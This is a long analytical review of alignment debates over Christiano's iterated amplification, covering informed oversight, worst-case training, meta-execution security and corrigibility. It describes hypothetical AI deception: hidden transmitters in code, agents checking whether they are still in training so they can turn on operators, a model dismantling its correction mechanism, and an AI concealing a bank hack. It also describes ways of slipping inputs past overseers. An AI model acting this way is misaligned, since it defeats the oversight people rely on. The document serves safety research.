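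A team that cares only about getting a particular result can start training straight away, while a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought such problems could plausibly add two years to development, which matters because Christiano wanted a competitive system.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. Training optimises the agent only for X, but may produce an agent that is itself trying to achieve Y, so that its actions serve both. On this account, the developers should worry less about accidental side effects than about something inside the program that is trying to produce them.

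A reader suggested replacing the narrow test with a learned model of how much people value any event in the world. The hidden signals would then lower the score. The reader admitted that this would take extraordinary accuracy, and the model would also have to detect that the program was sending signals.

### Three ways of being inexact

A perfect copy of a trustworthy programmer would not hide a transmitter in the code, because the programmer wouldn't. Yudkowsky asked how quickly this protection disappears as the copy gets worse, and thought the answer depended on the kind of error.

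One way to measure the error is to treat each output as a list of numbers and calculate the distance between the copy's output and the person's. Changing twenty characters in a 10,000-character program would produce only a small distance, but those twenty might turn on the transmitter. Yudkowsky expected a small distance of this kind to give almost no protection against a clever adversary.

The copy might instead behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. Yudkowsky thought that if developers knew for certain this was the only difference, they would have a pretty good guarantee of safety, because a slightly less intelligent Christiano would not hide transmitters either.

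Or the copy might be good enough that a human judge can't tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thought the guarantee would then no longer hold, since the copy could be doing anything the judge can't detect.

Developers can measure the distance between a copy and the original and hire judges to compare them, but neither method would show that the copy is only slightly less capable and otherwise the same. One reader thought the danger was smaller, arguing that a high-fidelity copy has only small errors and that turning an honest person into someone who disguises harmful plans would be a large one. But a large change in motive can make only a tiny difference to the outputs if the copy acts on that motive just once.

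### A dilemma about the learner

Yudkowsky used these points to pose a dilemma. To copy a person faithfully, a learning system must be able to represent something equivalent to an entire human brain, and he could not see how such a system would be less than a superintelligence. Since the scheme needs such a learner to start, developers would have a dangerous, unaligned AI before the first round. A weaker learner might be safe to run, but its copies of people might not be intelligent, human or reliably aligned.

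He doubted that there was a comfortable middle ground. Even people with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day would be hard to copy well enough that the copies stayed decent as members of a strange bureaucracy. He thought this alone would take a very powerful AI, and later rounds would require it to copy whole groups of such people. Developers would have to confine the AI so strictly that they could not even let it choose questions to put to people, so it would have to learn from a fixed set of examples. If they could instead make the learner trustworthy first, they could use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

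The dilemma assumes that a copy becomes less safe as it becomes less accurate. Christiano replied that his argument relied on the copies doing no harmful optimisation, not on their accuracy. He said imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place" and might be too incompetent to be useful, but he wanted to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment".

Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, tested this idea with a thought experiment. He asked whether people doing their best to help some aliens could avoid causing a catastrophe, even though the aliens' culture and brains were quite different from their own. Zhu at first doubted it, because there might be endless details about the aliens to get right. He later became more hopeful, reasoning that there are not many ways to destroy a civilisation and most of them are easy to recognise. If he is right, a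 copy that is trying to help can be wrong about a great deal and still be safe.

Another commenter objected to the word "superintelligence". Programs that beat people at predicting share prices do not try to escape, and the commenter saw no reason why a program that learned superhuman neuroscience should be different. Yudkowsky's argument does require the learner, or something it produces, to have aims of its own in addition to ability.

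### Informed oversight and worst-case training

Christiano's plan for keeping imperfect copies safe had two parts. The first was *informed oversight*, in which a smarter agent judges a weaker one and has some access to its reasoning, for instance by sharing weights with a model that explains what the weaker agent is doing. The smarter agent should then notice an action designed to have a bad side effect. The second was *reliability*, which means that the agent never behaves disastrously, even on inputs unlike those in training. He hoped to achieve this through adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the agent fail and training on them), verification (proving that it cannot fail), or transparency (understanding its internals well enough to see why it won't).

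Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the first part more formally. A strong agent B, with a utility function U, oversees a weaker agent A and gives each of A's actions y a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, then A can do no better than to maximise U. Such an estimate is hard to produce even when B is smarter than A. Suppose B values a working cube-solver at 10 and a hidden transmitter at −100. If A writes a program with both and B does not notice the transmitter, B gives A 10 points for a program worth −90.

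B can be as intelligent as A and still fail here if it lacks one piece of information. Christiano's original example was plagiarised art, where an overseer may be a good judge of a painting but not know the one it was copied from. In a later discussion, one participant attributed such gaps to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score and can give the agent knowledge that nobody wrote down. The overseer can study the same data, but there is no obvious guarantee that it will learn everything the agent did.

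Others had doubts about reliability. One commenter pointed out that adversarial training has to uncover every way an agent could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough for a catastrophe. The commenter also thought the difficulty of writing down what to prove might make verification unworkable. Shah was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight with strong interpretability tools, but much less so if it also needed verification.

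Christiano told Yudkowsky that both parts were hard, in addition to amplification itself. He said that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". That would have taken a proof of impossibility, and nobody offered one. The division outlasted the exchange. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting alignment into the difficulty of overseeing a system and the difficulty of avoiding catastrophic failures.

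### How many samples it takes to expose a bad predictor

Yudkowsky raised a numerical objection that drew on an earlier conversation in which, as he recalled it, Christiano had accepted that the scheme might need powerful, untrustworthy AIs to imitate people. The plan was to train a million varied predictors so that at least one would aim only to predict faithfully. Developers would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, ask a real person what they would do in those cases, and discard the predictors that had been wrong.

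Yudkowsky tried to work out how to do this. Each predictor would state a probability for every possible message a person might send, and after every real message, developers would update the odds between the predictors by Bayes' rule. He did not see how any real computer could do this, because the tables of probabilities would be too large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters.

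He then set the practical problem aside and counted the samples. A dishonest predictor wants a small chance of slipping in a harmful message. In the version that MIRI published, this chance is one in a million. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the predictor has to take that millionth from the messages a person might really send. Whenever a real person's message arrives, the dishonest predictor will have given it slightly too low a probability, and its odds against an honest predictor are multiplied by 999,999/1,000,000. After n samples, they have been multiplied by

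(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

A million samples therefore reduce the odds by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. To reach 1000:1, developers need 1,000,000 × ln 1000 samples, which is about 6.9 million. Yudkowsky rounded this to seven million samples, each of which was a person thinking for a day.

He doubled the figure because dishonest predictors can gamble. If part of a person's behaviour is as unpredictable as a coin toss, an honest predictor gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, while a dishonest one can give nearly all the probability to heads. This almost doubles its odds against the honest predictor if it is right and nearly eliminates it if it is wrong. If a million dishonest predictors spread their guesses across the possible results of ten tosses, about a thousand will be right every time, and each will have gained a lead of about 1000:1 over the honest predictor. Wiping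 out that lead takes seven million samples, and putting the honest predictor 1000:1 ahead takes another seven million.

| Samples from real people | Odds for the honest predictor against a dishonest one | The same, if the dishonest one first won a 1000:1 lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 368 |
| 7 million | 1,097 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 14 million | 1.2 million to 1 | 1,203 to 1 |

14 million samples may not be enough. The honest predictor would have much more weight than any one lucky rival, but about a thousand rivals together would have almost as much weight as it does. Yudkowsky also suspected, but was not sure, that developers would need 14 million samples for every bad predictor they wanted to remove. At one day of thinking per sample, 14 million samples would take about 38,000 years of work. If he was right, removing a million bad predictors would take 38 billion years.

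Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, eliminating bad predictors takes only O(1) samples for each one, a number that does not grow with the size of the problem. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but not a frightening one, and did not describe a method. His guess is clearly right in an easy case, where every predictor commits to a single answer, because one question on which they disagree eliminates all those that get it wrong. Yudkowsky's predictor is much harder to catch because it puts nearly all its probability where an honest one would.

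Yudkowsky thought the method would fail completely for imperfect imitations, and the formula suggests why. An honest but inaccurate predictor that assigns 1 per cent of its probability to things people would never say loses odds about 10,000 times faster than one that assigns a millionth to a harmful message, so the test would reject the honest predictor first. Christiano expected to overcome this problem too, because in his experience such problems were either impossible or much easier than the rest of alignment.

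This was the closest the exchange came to a cryptographic attack, because it had a particular procedure, an adversary with a strategy and a slowdown that anyone could calculate. But by then, Christiano no longer believed in the procedure. He had once listed it as an optional part of the scheme, one of three possible ways to train a reliable system. He had hoped to avoid the millionfold slowdown by representing the ensemble implicitly rather than running every predictor. He had since become quite pessimistic about that, partly because a million predictors would not be enough, and had turned to verification and transparency instead. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one was almost certainly fatal. So the calculation may have been correct without affecting his current proposal.

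### Gradient descent and "squiggles"

In July 2018, in the comments on the FAQ, Yudkowsky moved the argument from untrustworthy predictors to ordinary training. He complained that Christiano reasoned as though training for X produces X. He expected it to produce something that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles". Adversarial examples, which look normal to a person but make a model give absurd answers, reveal similar squiggles in image classifiers. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system would come across such inputs constantly, because any plan good enough to achieve a difficult goal is unusual. He did not think that more computing power, within realistic limits, would remove the squiggles.

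He also thought that developers could treat gradient descent as neutral only because it was weak, and that an optimiser able to reproduce human thinking from labelled examples might have aims of its own. Christiano asked whether he meant the optimiser or the model it found, and said that his own discussion was, in practice, always about cases where gradient descent is the optimiser.

Christiano did not find "squiggles" a useful term. If a system keeps meeting unusual inputs, developers can keep training it on them, and its average performance should recover. He was more worried about a rare error from which nobody can recover, such as a model dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. To prevent this, the model only has to stay well clear of catastrophe on every input, not match the intended behaviour exactly, and he hoped that leaving such a wide margin would not make the task much harder.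 Another participant doubted that anyone could separate catastrophic errors from ordinary ones, because if an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, many small errors in the same direction could add up to a catastrophe.

Christiano predicted that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training would probably work against adversarial examples, though he thought it takes a larger network to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, all machine learning systems of the time were still vulnerable, including ones that played games at a superhuman level. This counts against the hope that robustness comes automatically with ability, but it does not refute Christiano, because his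 prediction was about sufficiently large models with adversarial training and he never said how large was sufficient.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tested the technique in 2022 on a classifier meant to block any text continuation in which someone gets hurt. People used a software tool to help them search for failures, and the researchers trained the classifier on the failures they found. The researchers also set the classifier very conservatively, which is a small version of Christiano's wide margin. But Yudkowsky was concerned about models that might look for a chance to fail, which this classifier did not do.

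A model of that kind came up in the same FAQ thread. One participant imagined an agent that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on being helpful and 1 per cent on working out whether it is still in training, so that it can turn on its operators once it is not. Christiano accepted this as the threat that all his techniques had to address. He thought the searcher needed some advantage over the real world, such as being able to set the agent's internal states directly, or needing to find only an input that prompts a suspicious thought rather than a harmful act. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* later developed this approach. It also warns that just adding acceptable behaviour to the training score guarantees such behaviour only on average, and that the guarantee lapses when the inputs change.

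### From average performance to the worst case

Dai spotted a gap in the inductive argument. The amplified system has to catch any harmful optimisation that distillation introduces, but Christiano assumed only that the system performs well on average, so it might correctly inspect every possible model except the one that distillation produces.

Christiano answered that about half of the amplified system's work would be searching for inputs on which the current model misbehaves, so a system that failed at this would not be performing well on average. A 10 per cent failure rate would mean that a tenth of these tests fail, not that the model is dangerous on a tenth of its inputs. Ten independent tests with that failure rate would all miss the same fault only once in ten billion attempts, but in Dai's case the failures are not independent.

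To deal with this, Christiano turned to online learning, where a model is scored as it learns. Its *regret* is how much worse it has done in total than the best model in some comparison class. Typical limits on regret grow with the square root of the number of trials, T, and require no assumptions about the inputs. If the limit is 20√T, a model can fall at most 2,000 points behind the best model in the class over 10,000 trials, or 0.2 per trial, and at most 20,000 over a million, or 0.02 per trial.

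Dai objected that a model 1,000 points below its regret limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. Christiano agreed, and said that developers would then have to run the test 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of training. This works only if somebody scores the answers correctly. In Christiano's scheme the amplified system scores them, so a fault it cannot recognise never adds to the regret. He accepted that developers had to show that the overseer's task was manageable, and said that worst-case training would be less of a worry without this requirement.

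Dai also pointed out that the remaining errors might come after deployment, when human feedback could be too slow. Christiano said this was true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one could get its new training data from the world itself. He thought that if iterated amplification worked at all, there was a more than 50 per cent chance of reducing the human's part to small questions or eliminating it. He did not expect his approach to fail because of the learning theory, and thought the details could wait.

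### Small steps

Yudkowsky also doubted that such a complicated recursion would work soon enough, whatever its merits in theory. He expected months of "Project Chaos and Software Despair". Christiano replied that the recursion didn't have to work first time, because developers could practise on smaller systems whose failures were harmless. He compared his aim to writing a cryptography library. The first version and the first few attempts to scale it up take a lot of work, but after that people can run the same algorithms with larger security parameters as computers get faster. He gave alignment more than a one in three chance of being this kind of problem, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 per cent confident that it was not.

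The comparison with cryptography describes what Christiano hoped to build. A cryptographer who lengthens a key has specified an adversary and can estimate how much harder the adversary's work becomes. Christiano had no equivalent estimate for a more capable model.

Christiano's main reason for optimism was that the gap between overseer and model could stay small. In a 2017 Facebook conversation, which a forum user later reposted, Yudkowsky argued that anything able to predict complicated human judgements would contain a process as powerful as human intelligence, and that this process would kill its makers. He compared it with evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people with other goals. Christiano agreed that this would be a problem for people facing an arbitrarily powerful black box. But he said that people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they build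 one with an IQ of 200. He argued that gradient descent improves a model gradually, so developers can maintain alignment as they go instead of adding it to a model that is already very powerful.

Shlegeris guessed Yudkowsky would answer that the learner might already be powerful enough to contain unaligned optimisers at the first step, even if the model it produced was not very bright. He guessed Yudkowsky would also say that somebody else could build the IQ 200 system directly while careful developers trained a long series of assistants. Christiano replied that the first step needs only a subhuman AI like those that existed in 2017, so anyone who thought that step would fail should be able to say which existing systems could not be aligned or could not be used for amplification. Shlegeris suggested that those systems lacked the memory and planning needed to help much, and that the dangerous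 optimisers would appear when developers added those abilities.

In the 2018 comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano also rejected the comparison with evolution. Evolution involved no attempt to prevent its products from pursuing other goals, so he thought it showed that the problem exists but not how hard it is. He argued that developers can train on cases where the intended goal and other goals call for different actions, with an overseer nearly as capable as the model. He added that making an AI helpful was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about one complicated thing, and that this might work even without new techniques.

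A small gap between the overseer and the next model makes the model easier to follow, but it doesn't ensure that the overseer knows everything the model has learned. An overseer with an IQ of 199 could still miss the transmitter in the cube-solver. If it did, the model containing the transmitter would become part of the overseer in the next round.

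## Whether corrigibility survives when each agent sees only a little

Training can produce a faulty assistant, but a sound one can also go wrong because of something it reads. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage the group he is working with. If ten copies read the same argument, all ten become saboteurs, so a vote among them is useless.

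Voting helps against random failures. Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies fail independently at that rate and act only when two agree, the group fails on about three days in a trillion. He calls this reliability amplification. Security amplification is the harder task of combining corrigible agents into a group that is more difficult to attack than any of its members. An attack here means a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to.

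### Questions small enough to be safe

Christiano's proposed method is *meta-execution*, in which no agent has to look at the whole input. Each agent sees a short text, such as "Did [a] cause [b]?", with pointers in place of the details. It can open a pointer or pass it on unopened inside a new question.

Dai asked for a worked example and gave a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's outline, an agent considers each of the 19 places where the sentence could be split in two. For each split, it asks other agents what the two halves might mean, then asks which pair of meanings fits together best. The agents that compare the pairs work with descriptions of meanings and do not need to read the sentence. Christiano did not write out the full tree, which would have been enormous.

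He also sketched why the pieces should get simpler. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a certain random procedure produces the question Q, and let the complexity of Q be

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

Half the time, the procedure takes another random question and picks one of its subquestions. A subquestion that comes up in many contexts is therefore likely to appear. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Suppose 64 parent questions lead to it, each with 16 subquestions and a complexity of 40 bits. Its probability is then at least 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ÷ (2 × 16) = 2⁻³⁹, so its complexity is at most 39 bits. If only 16 parents led to it, the bound would be 41 bits, which is no improvement. The bound is lower than the parent's complexity only when the subquestion is general enough that its parent would be hard to guess.

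If questions keep getting simpler until they are simpler than the simplest attack on one agent, no agent ever sees an attack. Christiano was sure that the definition of complexity used in this argument was not the right one, and hoped for a better one.

He did propose a test of whether simple questions are safe. Ten people each trying a new question every 30 seconds could test about two million a year. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could in effect check 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on inputs with about that many possibilities, but unsafe at 10³⁰. An agent restricted to 100 million possible inputs sees very little, since that is only about 27 bits, and a vocabulary of just 500 words can form 125 million three-word phrases. The test could also miss rare attacks. One that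 occurs on average once in 100 million questions has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of that size.

Saunders had contrasted a low-bandwidth overseer, who receives an input in small pieces, with a high-bandwidth one, who sees it whole. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* compared the low-bandwidth version to a company where Alice can reach Bob in another department only through her boss, then the chief executive, then Bob's boss, and asked what this game of telephone gained. Saunders answered that people can search small inputs for attacks in advance, and that small inputs vary less, so later assistants are less likely to meet something unlike their training.

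The original scheme did not limit agents to a narrow view. In March 2016, Dai described the first assistant as an uploaded person with one day to think, and Christiano did not object. Christiano came up with security amplification that October. Dai later wished for a post warning readers in big letters to throw out their old intuitions, because the early agents in the new version would lack human common sense and think in very alien ways. Saunders thought having the older version in mind made some people optimistic about the scheme and led others to attack it.

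### Large pieces and small pieces

A bilingual person can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how. Dai had pointed out that this ability may work only on whole sentences in context, so people who each see one phrase could not use it. Christiano accepted this loss and wrote that after enough rounds the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He hoped that such an "impoverished overseer" could still reason well enough to learn what it needed from outside sources.

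In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai (2018) argued that corrigibility would suffer the same loss. When he tried to be corrigible himself, he noticed himself forming a picture of the user, working out what the request meant, and looking for an action that satisfied it, respected the user's values and, above all, kept the user in control. He could not say how he did most of this. A good secretary asked to clear tomorrow's calendar would check before cancelling a hospital appointment. Agents that each see one entry could ask whether the user would mind losing it, but only if they first suspected that "clear" might not mean "delete everything". Dai observed that people with a shallow understanding of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous.

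An attacker can corrupt an overseer who sees a task in large pieces, and the model then learns the corrupted judgement. But if the overseer sees only small pieces, the model learns to be literal-minded and misses what the user needs. Having the model learn from books, recordings and other people does not obviously help, since people outside the scheme can be corrupted too. A commenter asked why the size of the pieces should be the key issue, and at what size Dai thought the trouble began. Christiano replied that there are many reasons to consider an input safe, and that he had suggested relying on the safety of simple questions.

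Saunders replied that the limits apply only while an overseer is working. Beforehand, developers can spend as long as they like training overseers, testing them with hostile questions and writing a manual on how a task might go wrong when it is split up. This preparation should be safe because it happens under normal conditions. The question is then whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could teach someone to spot an ambiguity with the help of assistants, which is easier than spotting it alone in 15 minutes.

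Dai thought that instructions good enough for people who see so little would amount to a hand-written algorithm for modelling users, which a computer could run without those people. Christiano answered that such an algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, in which case iterated amplification could train a fast approximation to it. He put the chance that the scheme would work this way, if it worked at all, at about 50 per cent. Dai's alternative was therefore one of the outcomes Christiano hoped for, though nobody had the algorithm.

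Christiano suggested translating a text by first representing its meaning, then expressing that meaning in the other language. Agents could ask whether a phrase was an idiom, or how writers had used similar constructions. Dai pointed out that this requires the system to learn linguistics, which may be harder for a machine than translation. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on his scheme.

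Dai also asked what would happen if linguists were wrong about something. When an ordinary neural network translates a sentence badly, training adjusts the whole network. When a tree of millions of small answers produces a bad translation, it is hard to tell which answer was at fault. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking at each step how the answers below it should change. Christiano expected to add the bad translation to a stored body of experience that later decisions could draw on, but he was not sure how the mechanism should work. His outline makes it plausible that a group could translate without anyone reading a whole sentence, but it gives no reason to think the result would match a system trained directly on translations, as Dai thought it must to be competitive.

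### Two meanings of the word

Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that this is against its user's morals. He called this a failure of corrigibility, while Christiano called it a failure of competence. In Christiano's view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it.

Saunders had proposed two terms to distinguish such cases. An AI has *intent corrigibility* if it never deliberately works towards bad outcomes, and *consequence corrigibility* if its actions leave the user in control. An AI that robs a bank with its user's approval, but underestimates the police and gets the user sent to prison, lacks only consequence corrigibility. Even with these terms, Saunders and Christiano disagreed about how to classify Dai's original example. Saunders considered it a failure of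 intent corrigibility, because the AI had pursued a rough model of the user's morals too hard without asking questions.

Christiano and Dai had also misunderstood each other about a passage in *Universality and security amplification*. In it, an agent asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Christiano had presented this as an innocent-looking way to introduce incorrigible behaviour. Dai could not see the mistake because he assumed that the description would include uncertainty about the values. Christiano explained that the agent should ask what to do given that the description is only its best guess. It would then have a reason to check with the user and to reject any plan that included stopping the user from interfering. Dai estimated that more than 80 per cent of readers had probably been confused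 by the passage, since he and Saunders both were.

Eventually Dai concluded that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. The list in *Corrigibility* includes helping users clarify their preferences and stay in control of their resources. Dai had taken it to require roughly human skill at understanding people, but Christiano meant that the AI does these things to the best of its ability, however limited. Dai offered to publish a correction and asked Christiano to complete the sentence "It actually means ___." Christiano said he had no simple definition. He called Dai's post a reasonable response to what he had published, and a "reasonable but not decisive" objection to his current best guess. Dai added a note at the top of the post saying that he and Christiano used the word differently.

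The dilemma is weaker under Christiano's meaning of corrigibility, because a system can be corrigible even if working in small pieces may make it clumsy. Christiano hoped to start with a core of reasoning that did no incorrigible optimisation and became more competent with amplification, including at understanding users. Dai then asked whether such a system could safely learn enough to attract users and protect their interests against rivals. He expected it to be much more dangerous than a human assistant when it first reached human-level ability, because it would have started without a human's understanding of people. Christiano saw reasons it could be more dangerous and reasons it could be less, and said that understanding the user was only one of many things that mattered.

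Zhu doubted that good intentions would be enough, because he feared that a well-meaning AI would fail to recognise which of its actions were momentous. He described an awkward friend who read clever replies from slips of paper on a date. Persuading the friend to leave the slips at home is easy, but explaining what was wrong in a way that prevents the next mistake is hard. Christiano replied that an AI needs little philosophical skill to notice that a permanent, binding agreement is a big deal, even if judging the agreement is very hard. He thought subtle, well-meant catastrophes would be rare, while Zhu expected them by default. Their argument had moved from what corrigibility is to how much it protects people, and neither had a way to measure that.

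### An input that is a program

Dai's dilemma is mostly about what agents lose when they see less. Eric Langlois, who like Dai won money in Christiano's contest, questioned whether limiting what each agent sees makes the group secure. In his entry on *Prize for probable problems*, he argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, so some arrangement of agents could run any program described in its input. For example, one pointer could lead to the contents of a Turing machine's tape and another to the position of its head.

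The framework allows a group to have this ability but does not guarantee it. Langlois noted, however, that computer systems acquire it very easily. The processor instruction "mov", which copies data from one place to another, is enough to carry out any computation. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who cannot add code to a program chains together fragments of its existing code. Langlois suspected that any group useful enough to answer general questions would offer similar opportunities.

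Suppose the agents help people follow written procedures. One agent handles steps such as "add one to the count on line 3", and another handles steps such as "if the count on line 3 is zero, go to step 17; otherwise, subtract one". Neither step would corrupt anyone, and both could easily pass Christiano's test for attacks. But with enough of these steps, someone can write any program, and the group will run it without anyone having to deceive or persuade a single agent. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with his moral people operating a Turing machine, but in Langlois's version an outsider supplies the program.

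Christiano had already accepted that safe pieces do not guarantee a safe whole, and Langlois's argument is another reason to think so. Christiano described it as an intuition pump for why security amplification is likely to be harder than it looks.

Still, running a stranger's program is different from obeying it. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, but is designed to keep that code away from the user's files. A group of agents could similarly treat the result of a long procedure as a stranger's claim and decide separately what to do about it. To break a particular version of the scheme, someone would have to produce an input whose program takes control of the group's final answer. Langlois did not describe such an input, and there was no fully specified group for him to attack.

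Saunders also answered a likely defence, that developers might accept that the group can run any program and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or rarely work. Agents who see only single steps are badly placed to notice that the steps add up to an attack. Narrowing their view would then make each agent safer but the group less safe. Christiano later noted that meta-execution could not achieve security amplification on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

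### The basin of attraction

If each round of training can introduce small errors, whatever the agents see, the scheme needs a way to keep those errors from building up. *Corrigibility* explains why Christiano expected corrigible agents to do this. An agent normally wants its successors to share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it is slightly wrong about those preferences, it knows that the overseer would want the errors corrected. Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, a region from which systems tend to move towards acceptable behaviour. He compared their path to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

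Suppose, as a toy model, that each round adds one unit of error and the agent removes a fifth of the error it inherits. The total levels off at 5 units, whereas without correction it would reach 100 after 100 rounds. Now suppose that an agent with more than 10 units no longer wants correction. If it removes only a twentieth of the error it inherits each round, the total rises toward 20 and passes 10 in the fourteenth round. Christiano's claim therefore requires correction fast enough to keep the system inside the basin. He did not estimate how fast errors would be added or removed.

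His argument also depends on why the agent accepts correction. He imagined an AI that turns off when its overseer presses a button because the overseer wants it off and it cares about what the overseer currently wants. He thought an AI that accepts correction only as a means to shared long-term goals would be fragile, since a slight difference in those goals would make it an adversary. He expected an AI to predict fairly easily that people object to being misled, and to get better at this as it became more capable. But he limited the claim to situations like those in training, and granted that learned corrigibility does not protect a system from its own unreliability.

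Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. He doubted that training on examples would find it, or that whatever training found would survive large increases in intelligence. In the July 2018 comments on the FAQ, he compared a corrigible AI to a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is prime and is otherwise perfectly rational. Such a mind may be possible, but its general reasoning would keep leading it towards noticing that 51 is 3 × 17. He thought deference was similarly unnatural. A person might learn to defer to aliens who eat babies, but Yudkowsky would not expect the deference to last if that person became far more intelligent and could rewrite their own thoughts.

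According to Christiano, Yudkowsky wanted a principle of corrigibility simple enough for people to formalise and check, because a system that looks corrigible below human level might behave very differently once it reconsiders the principle at a higher level. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons rather than to be a principle it considers explicitly, and he thought people could instil it by supervising the steps. He saw about a 50 per cent chance of finding some clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance.

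Yudkowsky and Christiano were describing different kinds of agent. Yudkowsky's has its own way of deciding what is best, and must keep deferring even when it concludes that something else would be better. Christiano's is trying to help its overseer from the start, so it can accept correction without setting aside a goal of its own. Yudkowsky's analogy applies to Christiano's scheme if training produces an agent with independent aims. Whether it does was also the main question in their dispute about distillation, and neither analogy is evidence about it.

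People have continued to debate the word "corrigibility". Shah and Yudkowsky's 2022 conversation refers to *Corrigibility*, as does a June 2024 series by Max Harms, which proposes corrigibility as an AI's only target and reviews earlier writing on the subject. By March 2026, a LessWrong post was discussing corrigibility in the published constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Another post that June was titled *Against Corrigibility*.

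### Corrigible to whom

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The valet can influence the will just by choosing which album goes on top. A representative selection seems fairer, but the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, a time he misremembers. Armstrong asks whether the valet should leave control with the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

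The case is harder still if the billionaire wants to learn what makes a good charity, because almost anything the valet teaches him will shape his values. Armstrong argued that no list of forbidden techniques would be enough, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could change anyone's mind in an hour of pleasant conversation. Developers would have to judge the outcome by what the person ought to value. An AI that could make that judgment would already have solved most of the problem of human values and could pursue those values directly, so strong corrigibility would add little. Weaker forms might still be useful while people were building such an AI.

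Christiano replied that people can ask an AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants to make the user believe X, the user can object and it will stop. If it lies, further questions will tend to expose inconsistencies unless it invents an elaborate set of lies. He hoped to define corrigibility by the difference between an AI that gives honest answers and one that works hard to deceive, since there seemed to be no middle ground between them. Armstrong thought this definition was better than earlier ones but answered that true statements can mislead. For example, a manipulative valet could say he was trying to help the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

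Dai asked about an AI that openly offers to present the arguments for and against valuing X, without manipulating anyone, but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy and is very good at explaining things. The user questions it, gets honest answers, and ends up with the wrong view. If the AI is corrigible to the user as they were before the conversation, nothing pulls it back towards that person's values, so there is no basin. If it is corrigible to the user as they are now, the basin may exist, but the AI can move it.

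Christiano chose the present user and accepted that the basin moves. He wanted the AI to change people's values only in ways they would want, so that they were no worse off than if they had reflected without it. Dai worried that small errors could still compound, and that many users would not know clearly how they wanted their values to change. Christiano agreed that these problems were separate from corrigibility, and considered them less urgent. He thought that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the past few centuries might have done more than AI would to alter people's values in ways they had not endorsed. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it.

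Shah answered Armstrong by describing corrigibility as wanting to help people, together with knowing enough to do it sensibly. Suppose the valet encourages the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. Shah called this corrigible if the valet has noticed how frugal his employer is, and incorrigible if the valet wants to make comparing charities easier for himself. The two conversations could be identical, so a critic could not prove the valet incorrigible with a transcript. Shah agreed that such a case would be hard to test, but thought developers could still train an AI in a way that made them highly confident of its motives.

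## What each side would have accepted as a refutation

A critic who cannot rely on transcripts needs to know what other evidence would count. Christiano answered this in spring 2018 by offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky set out his own conditions around the same time.

### The terms of the prize

Under the rules in *Prize for probable problems*, anyone could post a link to an essay, a paper or some code by 20 April, and older work was eligible. Christiano would pick one to three favourites and divide at least $10,000 among them, but he did not promise that his choices would be defensible. He did not intend the contest to be fair. He had not explained his ideas clearly, so even if they were badly wrong, other people might struggle to say why. He said he would not treat the lack of a refutation as a sign that the approach was promising.

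Christiano listed six obstacles that might make iterated amplification fail. Some important parts of thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely. Amplification might need the deep theory of cognition that MIRI was looking for. It might magnify certain errors that nobody could control. Corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn or unable to survive amplification. Guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case might be impossible, and so might informed oversight, even if amplification worked well. Since he already knew about these obstacles, a critic gained little by pointing one out. He wanted entries showing that the natural ways of fixing a problem "systematically fail".

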